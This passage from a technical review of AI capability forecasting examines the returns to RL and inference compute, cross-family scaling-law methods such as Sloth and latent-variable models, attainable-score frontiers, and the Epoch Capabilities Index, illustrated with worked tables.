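Ord then estimated what it would take to match the hundredfold increases in pretraining that separated successive GPT models up to GPT-4. Earlier work suggested that a hundredfold increase in training was worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would need a millionfold increase. Ord's rates amount to a simple formula:

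gain ∝ log P + ⅔ log I + ⅓ log R

Here P is pretraining compute, I is inference compute and R is RL compute.

Scaling up RL still added little to total training compute at first, because RL started so small. In Ord's example, if o1's RL compute was 1% of its pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the period when RL could be scaled up with little extra compute was nearly over, and that further gains would have to come from inference, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

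Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both the estimate and the conclusion. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes depend on only a few points. Better methods can also make RL more efficient. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the recommended recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3.

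Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 was also far more favourable to RL than Ord's formula. Epoch estimated that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, while Ord's formula would require a 27-fold increase in post-training compute for the same benefit. They probably disagree partly because Epoch seems to credit post-training with the benefit of longer reasoning, which Ord counts as inference.

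Epoch AI estimates that the inference price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. Falling prices weaken Ord's claim that the costs will persist, but the newest capabilities are still expensive when they first appear.

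### Exchange rates between training and inference

Before reasoning models existed, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much extra inference compute could replace a given amount of training compute. It studied methods such as generating many answers and keeping the best one, and found that the amount needed depended on the task.

| Type of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
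|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier parts | about 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with cheaply checked answers, such as code and formal proofs | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

Ord used the top of the range for reasoning tasks, a thousandfold increase in inference for a hundredfold saving in training. At the bottom of the range, RL would need to scale up 10,000-fold, rather than a millionfold, to match a new GPT generation.

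*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate using data from reasoning models. It groups models by training compute and averages the ten best scores at each level of token use. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The paper concludes that making up for one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

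The token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which doesn't quite support that figure. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Suppose both models follow Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the larger one generates 10,000 tokens per answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter.

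| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Parameters | 289 billion | 91 billion |
| Tokens per answer | 10,000 | 144,000 |
| Inference compute per answer (FLOP) | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total after 1 million answers (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Total after 10 billion answers (FLOP) | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

In this example, the smaller model takes 90% less compute to train but uses 4.5 times as much per answer, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude more. It uses less total compute until each model has written about 440 million answers. If the smaller model instead needed 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, the larger one would use less in total after about 65 million answers. A popular chatbot would write more answers than either threshold, while a research group running a few thousand difficult problems would write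 far fewer.

The groups of models also came from different developers and dates, so better methods may explain part of the gap between them. Ruiloba Portilla makes a cleaner comparison between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times the training compute. It gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. In every release period, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, so extra inference can replace only a limited amount of training.

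### When one efficiency number is enough

If capability depends on the resources a model uses, comparing two models means comparing two curves. Tom Cunningham of METR sets out ways to do this in *Metrics of Agent Ability* (July 2026). Each model has a function s(x), its score after using an amount x of money, tokens or time. If a new model reaches every score with the same fraction of the resources the old model needed, its curve is the old curve shifted left on a logarithmic scale, and one efficiency number describes the improvement. If the slope changes, the saving depends on the target score, so one number is not enough.

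In the following example, the old model scores 50% at $1 per task and gains one logit with each tenfold increase in spending. One successor reaches every score at a tenth of the old model's cost. The other also scores 50% at $1 but gains two logits with each tenfold increase.

| Spending per task | Old model | Shifted curve | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| $1 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
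| $10 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| $100 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The model with the steeper curve looks worse than the old model at 10 cents, equal at $1 and much better at $10. It reaches 88% for a tenth of what the old model costs, but reaching 73% takes about a third of the old model's cost.

Evidence from real models suggests that slopes do change. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI with token budgets far above the usual ones. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, but they used significantly fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve in only four of the six. The gains came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

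The inference budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, estimated time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

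### Comparing developers fairly

The simplest way to compare developers is to give their models equal token budgets, but the size of the budget can change the result. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, averaged across models, though this figure is imprecise because they used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. A developer whose model makes good use of long attempts would therefore look better with a large budget on FrontierMath, but hardly any different on SWE-Bench Pro.

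Two models can also use different amounts of compute for the same number of tokens. The larger gpt-oss model has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so each token from the larger model takes about 40% more compute. Comparing models at an equal budget in dollars accounts for this difference and is more useful to customers. But prices include profit margins, so a price cut can make a model look more capable at a given budget when neither its abilities nor its efficiency has changed. A budget in FLOP would be best for studying training efficiency, but most closed developers don't publish parameter counts.

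McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as whole curves over a wide, shared range of budgets. These show whether one developer's lead holds at every budget and whether scores are still rising when the test stops. The test rules also have to match. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points without it.

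Human performance can provide a common scale. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The horizon has no finite value if the agent is better at every budget.

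### Longer tasks cost more

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explicitly disagrees with Ord, arguing that spending per task rises partly because models attempt longer tasks. Higher spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming less efficient, so Redwood measures the cost of inference as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work.

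Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. One model completes a one-hour task for $5, and its successor completes a ten-hour task for $50. Spending has risen tenfold, but both models cost 5% as much as the person. Ord's concern applies if the successor instead costs $500. Its cost would then have risen from 5% to 50% of the human cost, and another increase like that would make it more expensive than hiring someone.

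Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. It allows for exceptions, such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more inference relative to human cost.

AISI's measurements give Redwood some support. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed rose with human working time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so token use grows no faster than human working time. But these figures count only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, and typical attempts may use many more. A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, so two developers' models can look equally capable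 on short tasks even if one would do much better on long ones.

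## Statistical models that put model families on one line

Better text, better architecture and more post-training all change how much capability a developer gets out of its training compute. Outsiders usually can't measure each of these separately, but they can estimate the combined effect if the developer has released a family of models. They fit a line of capability against compute for each family, then look for a conversion that makes the lines coincide. The developer fixed effects in the MIT regression were a crude version of this method, with the same slope for every developer and only one benchmark at a time.

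### A common scale for 77 models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) built a common scale from benchmark scores. It used 77 base models from 21 families, including Llama 2, Qwen, Pythia and several families trained mainly on code. Each model had scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems).

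They began with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. It then finds another, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%, so three numbers per model hold almost all the information in the eight scores.

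The first component represents general ability. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, from 0.55 for GSM8K down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The second component is higher for models that do well on maths and code relative to commonsense tests, and the third mostly reflects programming.

If S stands for a model's three component values and C for its training compute, the method assumes that

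S = θ log₁₀C + ν

logit(score on another task) = β·S + α

Each family has its own θ and ν, while all families share β and α. Families may therefore differ in how much capability they get from compute, but two models with equal S should score the same on any further task, whoever trained them.

To check the first equation, Ruan and colleagues plotted the first component against log compute for twelve model families. A straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in each family. But some families have very few models in the data. Llama 2 has only three, so its near-perfect fit is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it appears.

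For the second equation, they picked a task and estimated β and α from all the models together. This gives each model a predicted logit, P = β·S + α. They then converted P into compute, with Llama 2 as the reference family. Within Llama 2, P rises along a line, P = w log₁₀C + b, and solving for C gives

log₁₀C_eq = (P − b)/w

A model's C_eq is the compute that Llama 2's recipe would need to match it. All the families should fall on one S-curve when plotted against C_eq.

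The last conversion only stretches and shifts P, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of any prediction. It also doesn't use the model's own training compute. A model's position on the horizontal axis comes entirely from its benchmark scores, so the method can place GPT-4 on the curve even though OpenAI never published its compute.

### How well it predicted stronger models

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models score near zero and larger ones suddenly improve. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's and removed GSM8K from the inputs, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted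 from their mean squared errors.

| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from the components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 more models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions held up.

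Some of the advantage comes from the extra information the components contain. To predict a model's multiplication score, the method uses the model's results on MMLU, HumanEval and other tests, which nobody has until the model exists. The baseline uses only compute, which a developer can choose in advance. The experiment therefore shows that one ability can be predicted from others across families, but not that a forecaster could have predicted these models' scores from their compute budgets, which would also require extending each family's line. Ruan and colleagues say that the method mainly suits the study of post-training and doesn't carry over directly to pretraining.

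The same applies to their results on agents. They held out the strongest models on two tests of multi-step tasks and predicted those models' scores from the results of weaker models. The typical error was 1.5 points for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and 6 points for GPT-4 on AgentBoard. HumanEval had the largest weight in both predictions, so programming ability was the best guide to how well a model would do as an agent.

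Equivalent compute can also measure how much a technique helps. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores when models answered directly and another when the prompt made them reason step by step. By these curves, a model needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP of Llama 2-equivalent compute to score 50% with step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 × 10²⁵ without it, a 46-fold difference. For a score of 20%, the difference is only 12-fold. The curves have different slopes, so the compute gain from the technique depends on the score chosen for the comparison.

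### When the slopes differ

The same problem arises between families. Suppose family A scores 0.8 log₁₀C − 19 in logits on some benchmark, and family B scores 0.6 log₁₀C − 14.2. Both reach 0.2 logits at 10²⁴ FLOP. To find the A-equivalent compute of a model from family B, set the two formulas equal and solve for A's compute. Dividing by B's own compute gives B's multiplier relative to A:

log₁₀M = 6 − 0.25 log₁₀C

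| Training compute (FLOP) | Score of A | Score of B | A-equivalent compute of B | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 20% | 27% | 3.2 × 10²² | 3.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 55% | 55% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| 10²⁶ | 86% | 80% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.32 |

A forecaster who measures B's advantage on small models and treats it as constant will estimate that B's 10²⁶ FLOP model has 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, which is ten times too much. The forecaster predicts a score of 90%, but the model scores 80%. A constant multiplier works only if the slopes are equal, because then the term with log₁₀C disappears.

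When the slopes differ, the estimated efficiency gap also depends on which family is the reference. At 10²² FLOP, B's model matches an A model trained with 3.2 times as much compute. But A's model at 10²² FLOP matches a B model trained with 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a ratio of 4.6. Both figures are correct because they compare the families at different scores.

Real families differ by more than A and B do. In Ruan and colleagues' published lines, the first component for Llama 2 rises by 0.52 with each tenfold increase in compute, about as much as it would if scores on all eight benchmarks rose by 20 points. The slope is 0.13 for Meta's older OPT family and 0.58 for Code Llama. The next table applies the conversion to five of these lines. It covers only general ability, and some values at 10²⁴ FLOP are extrapolated slightly beyond the compute used for a family's largest model.

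| Family | Slope | Llama 2 multiplier at 10²³ FLOP | Llama 2 multiplier at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.43 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Code Llama | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Qwen is ahead of Qwen 1.5 at the lower level of compute but behind it at the higher one. Falcon is even with Llama 2 at the lower level but needs more than twice the compute to match it at the higher one.

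Differences in recipe may not explain all of the variation in slope between families. The components are sums of raw scores, which follow S-curves. OPT, Pythia and other families with shallow slopes consist mostly of weak models, which are still near the flat bottom of the curve on tests such as GSM8K. A family of larger models trained the same way might have a steeper line. Multipliers are therefore most reliable between families that cover the same range of compute and have similar scores.

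### Shared slopes and separate starting points

Fitting a separate slope for each family matches past data better but makes forecasts more sensitive to chance errors. Suppose a family has two models a factor of ten apart in compute, and each result includes a chance deviation of about 0.2 logits. If an analyst extends the line through both points by another factor of 100, the forecast will typically be off by 0.7 logits. If the analyst instead starts from the larger model and uses a slope of 0.7 logits per factor of ten, taken from other families, the chance error stays at 0.2 logits. For family A or B, the borrowed slope is wrong by 0.1, which adds another 0.2 logits of error over the factor of 100, but it still gives the better forecast.

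Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, follow this reasoning. They consider David Owen's single curve for all models too rigid, and the original form of the method by Ruan and colleagues too flexible, since it needs several models from a family before it can say anything about the next. In Sloth, every family has its own starting point on each latent skill, and all families share the slopes:

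skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N log D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Only α depends on the model family. The formula comes from economics, where analysts use it to compare how efficiently firms turn labour and capital into output. Each benchmark score then follows an S-curve as a weighted sum of a few skills increases, starting from the score that guessing would give.

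This formula, unlike a curve in total compute, allows two models with equal compute and equally good recipes to differ in capability if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. This explains some of the apparent scatter between developers, since several deliberately train small models for a long time.

Maia Polo and colleagues collected results for 30 model families on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They counted base and instruction-tuned models as separate families, for a total of 53, because tuning can shift the skills by different amounts. In the main test, they held out all but the smallest model in one family at a time and predicted the larger models' scores. Their model, Sloth, often had lower errors than simpler formulas. On some benchmarks it did nearly as well with a single starting point for all families, so the family made little difference there once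 parameter count (N) and training tokens (D) entered separately.

The team also used the skills to predict results on tests outside the leaderboard. After fitting Sloth without Llama 3 70B, they estimated that model's skills and predicted its HumanEval score from them with decent accuracy. In the same way, they predicted how often the largest models in three families would find a right answer to maths problems within a given number of attempts. Both tests are closer to real forecasts than those by Ruan and colleagues, because the only inputs for the held-out model were its size, its training tokens and the scores of smaller models in its family.

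In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Sloth's, keep the shared slopes but treat each family's starting point, α, as a random draw from a bell curve that describes all families. When a family has only one tested model, the estimate of its α moves towards the average, which guards against reading too much into a single result. The method also produces prediction intervals, whereas Sloth gives only point predictions.

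The team fitted it to 285 models from 170 families, or 1.7 models per family, and settled on four skills. For about ten held-out models with smaller siblings in the data, nearly all the observed scores fell inside the 95% intervals. Collecting more models would not narrow these intervals much, because most of their width came from the spread of scores around the fitted curve, not from uncertainty about the curve itself.

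The statistical guarantees are weaker in practice than in theory. In simulations with ten benchmarks, the nominal 95% interval for one benchmark's baseline contained the true value in 90% of trials with 100 families, but only 53% with 200. Coverage for the effects of parameters and tokens, which matter more for forecasting, stayed much closer to 95%.

### A plain baseline wins

Cai and colleagues also compared their method with Sloth and with several simple formulas on the same held-out models. The table gives the average error over all benchmarks.

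| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Compute only | 14.2 |
| Parameters and tokens | 11.0 |
| Family and compute | 4.8 |
| Family, parameters and tokens | 6.1 |
| Sloth, best version | 5.9 |
| Sloth, worst version | 11.7 |
| Latent-variable model with four skills | 7.1 |

The most accurate method, which was also one of the simplest, fits each benchmark separately, with the same slope on log compute for every model family but a different intercept for each. Cai and colleagues write that their own latent-variable model "slightly underperforms" this baseline and argue that it is easier to interpret. The latent-variable model's errors were 2.3 points larger than the baseline's, a difference of about 50%.

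The baseline probably benefits from giving each family a separate starting point on each of the twelve benchmarks, while the latent-variable model describes a family with only four numbers. On MMLU, where a smaller model's score is a good predictor of a larger one's in the same family, the baseline's error was 2.6 points and the latent-variable model's was 9.5. On MATH Level 5, the baseline's error was 8.2 points and the latent-variable model's was 3.4, perhaps because small models score so low on hard maths that scores on other benchmarks are more informative.

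Knowing a model's family as well as its compute removes about half the error of a compute-only forecast on nine of the twelve benchmarks, where the average error falls from 8.9 points to 4.2. Across all twelve, the reduction is two-thirds, but that overstates the value of knowing the family because the compute-only formula did so badly on the other three. On GPQA, it was off by 23 points. Guessing gives 25% on that test, and the best models with 10²⁴ FLOP score only a little over 40%, so predicting 30% for every model would probably have been more accurate. The formula had similar trouble on BIG-Bench Hard and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

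The paper is unclear about whether the training data included other models from the held-out models' families. One passage implies that it did not. In that case the family baseline would have had no starting point, and its low error would be hard to explain. Elsewhere the paper says that smaller models from those families stayed in the data, which is more plausible. If so, the gap between 8.9 and 4.2 points measures the benefit of having already tested a smaller model from the same family.

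The skills are harder to interpret than their names suggest. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, a skill they inferred largely from maths tests, depended mainly on model size and very little on training tokens. Cai and colleagues, using a similar formula and overlapping data, found that mathematical skill depended more on tokens (coefficient 0.77) than on size (0.43).

The method can interpolate between existing models, but it is also a poor guide to designs that nobody has tried. For a budget of 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, Cai and colleagues' fit gives an optimum of 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematical skill, but 71 billion parameters and only 0.15 trillion tokens for commonsense reasoning. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 23 billion parameters and 0.46 trillion tokens. Both of the fit's token counts are at the edge of the range the team allowed.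 Hoffmann's loss formula penalises a model that is too small or has seen too little text, whereas a skill that rises steadily with log N and log D has no such penalty, so the optimum usually lies at an extreme.

### The best attainable score

Zhang and colleagues estimate the upper edge of the scatter without explaining the differences between families. They fit an S-curve so that 98% of post-trained models fall below it. The curve shows how well a base model with a given amount of pretraining compute can perform after good post-training.

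They fit the curve by quantile regression. Ordinary regression penalises errors above and below the curve equally, so its curve ends up near the average. Quantile regression uses the pinball loss, which here adds 0.98 for each point by which a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it scores below. Raising the curve slightly lowers the loss by 0.98 per point for every model above it and raises the loss by 0.02 per point for every model below it. The fit settles where these changes balance, with 2% of models above the curve.

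They could have fitted the curve to the best score at each level of compute, but a maximum tends to rise simply because more people try, and a single odd result can easily distort it. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose name includes "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%.

A simple S-curve was enough, because a more flexible curve was no more accurate. The team fitted each to one period and measured how far the share of models below it in the next period differed from 98%. Averaged across ranges of compute, the difference was 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve, 2.4 for the more flexible curve, and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

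How long the boundary stays valid depends on the task. It was stable on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MuSR, less stable on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and least stable on MATH Level 5. Nearly all the models that the team tested itself also scored below the old boundaries, except in mathematics, where newer models with a lot of compute scored well above the old boundary.

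In a second analysis, by number of parameters, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a recent model, takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The boundary fitted to the leaderboard puts the attainable maths score at 10²⁴ FLOP at only 54%, so a forecast based on it in 2026 would have been far too low.

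Post-training explains much of this pattern. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary, so better post-training can add little. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, they score far below it. Pretraining compute therefore gives a durable forecast mostly on tasks where post-training adds little. Reinforcement learning adds compute that the horizontal axis doesn't include, so the boundary for mathematics will probably keep moving.

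Zhang and colleagues call the boundary "attainable" and describe it as a level that a competent developer can reliably reach, but 49 out of 50 models in the data scored below it. It is a realistic target for a developer who can try many post-training recipes and keep the best, but too optimistic as a forecast for a single attempt.

The boundary also depends on which models people upload. If hobbyists doubled the number of entries at some level of compute and all the new ones were weak, the old top 2% would become the top 1%, and the boundary would fall even though no model had got worse. Entry counts vary widely in the study, where 633 of the leaderboard models are versions of Llama 3 8B, while other bases have only a dozen or so. The boundary at each base model's level of compute therefore partly reflects how many people fine-tuned that model and how well.

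### New families and wrong compute figures

Predicting from a boundary requires only the base model's compute, while predicting from a family line also requires scores from earlier models in the family. Maia Polo and colleagues name this requirement as Sloth's main limitation. For a developer's first model, the analyst has to use the average family instead. The random starting points that Cai and colleagues use could at least give this prediction an interval that reflects its uncertainty, but the interval would have to be wide enough to cover the whole spread between families.

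The same problem arises whenever an established developer changes its training recipe. In the data from Ruan and colleagues, the lines for Meta's first two Llama families cross at about 10²³ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the older recipe would need nearly twice as much compute as the newer one to reach the same general ability. Extending the first family's line to forecast a large Llama 2 model would therefore have underestimated its ability. Forecasts of frontier models usually face this problem, because a new flagship tends to use new data and new post-training, and often has no smaller models in its family that outsiders can test first.

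Family lines also hide errors in compute estimates. The MIT study overstated the compute of DeepSeek V3 19-fold. If an analyst made the same error for every model in a family, the family's points would all move right by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. The family would look 19 times less efficient than it is, but the line would fit as well as before, so the residuals would not reveal the mistake.

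Forecasts for the next model remain correct as long as the analyst overstates its compute by the same factor. If the developer instead publishes the true figure and the slope is 0.8, the forecast will be 1 logit too low, for example 50% instead of 73%.

Errors that grow with model size are worse, because they change the slope. If a family's true slope is 0.8, and compute is estimated correctly for a small model at 10²³ FLOP but as 3 × 10²⁵ for a larger model that used 10²⁵, the slope will appear to be 0.65. Overestimates like this can make a family's returns to compute appear to diminish.

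Contamination and training aimed at particular tests can affect the family's starting point in the same way. Zhang and colleagues devised a check for this that needs no compute figures. If scores on two maths tests are both S-curves in log compute, their logits should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. A model trained on one test's questions would score higher on that test than the line predicts. They compared 90 models on MATH-500, which came out before all of them, and on the AIME 2025 competition, which took place after some of them were released. Models released after the competition scored slightly higher on it than their MATH-500 results implied, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The check can't detect training on both tests.

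No line can be fitted for closed models whose training compute is undisclosed. The method by Ruan and colleagues can still calculate how much compute Llama 2's recipe would have needed to match GPT-4, but without GPT-4's own compute, nobody can say whether OpenAI reached that level through better methods or more compute. For these models, equivalent compute is a ranking by score expressed in FLOP, and it serves the same purpose as a capability index that doesn't use compute.

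## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

The family methods work best when every model has been tested on the same benchmarks. Over several years that condition fails, because a benchmark that separated the models of 2022 is too easy for those of 2026. A capability index solves this problem by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. It doesn't use training compute or release dates, so an analyst can plot the results against either without having assumed a relationship between them.

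### Putting different tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard S-curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is steep, scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a small range of capability.

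A made-up case shows how this links models that share no test.

| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Beech | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Cedar | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Elm | not tested | 88% | 3 |

We can set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so the capabilities of Ash, Beech and Cedar are the logits of their old scores. On the new test, Beech's logit is −2 and Cedar's is 0. Their capabilities differ by one unit, so the new test's slope is 2. Cedar scores 50%, so the new test's difficulty equals Cedar's capability, which is 2. Elm's 88% is a logit of 2, which puts its capability one unit above the difficulty, at 3. The method therefore predicts that Elm would score 95% on the old test.

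The link depends entirely on Beech and Cedar. If Beech had scored 27% on the new test, perhaps because its developer had trained it on similar questions, the slope would be 1 and Elm's capability would be 4.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the parameters together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with fewer than four scores. The fit minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularisation, strength 0.1). Without a penalty, the capability estimate for a model that failed every question would have no lower limit, because lowering it would always improve the fit slightly.

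The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%. GPT-5, released 29 months later, has an estimated capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%, only ten points higher.

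Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, those two models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points.

### How certain the index values are

The paper's error bars show how far one model's estimated capability can change before the fitting error rises by 5%. They measure sensitivity and have no stated probability.

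The public index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, uses a fuller statistical model. Epoch AI treats each score as a draw from a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ_b is a noise level estimated for each benchmark. With a σ_b of 5 points, a model expected to score 50% is typically off by 5 points, and one expected to score 95% by 2.2. Small differences near the top of a benchmark therefore get more weight than they did under least squares, and noisy benchmarks get less.

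The model yields many sets of values that are consistent with the data, and Epoch rescales each set to put the two anchors at 130 and 150. The anchors therefore have no error bars, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, and 34 points wide for Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023. Two models far above GPT-5 share much of their uncertainty because stretching the scale moves both, so their intervals can overlap even when the data rank them fairly clearly.

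A model's score also changes when new results come in. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in the data for Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models and 152.6 in September, a drop equal to about two months of frontier progress.

### Capability against training compute

The table below sets index values beside Epoch AI's compute estimates for eight models with published weights.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Index |
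|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 | 141.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

The models here were trained with nearly the same compute, but their index values span 7.4 points. Differences in release date explain part of that spread. DeepSeek gained 4.3 points in six months with almost no extra training compute, and GLM's developer, Z.ai, gained 3.2 in three months. But Qwen3 and gpt-oss were released 11 days apart and differ by 5 points, although their intervals overlap. Even when models differ much more in compute, the scatter can completely hide its effect. Epoch estimates that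 xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it labels the estimate speculative. That is about 120 times DeepSeek-V3.2's compute, but Grok 4's index value is only one point higher.

To express such differences in compute, an analyst needs to know how much capability extra compute buys. Ho and colleagues use the formula

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k within families, so that better methods wouldn't inflate it, and then calculated b for each frontier model, leaving out distilled ones. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The earlier study of published losses had found a factor of 2.8.

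Only three families had enough data, with four models each, and Meta trained all of them.

| Family used for k | k | Index points per tenfold compute | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 10 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 11 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 7 | 20 (7 to 50) |

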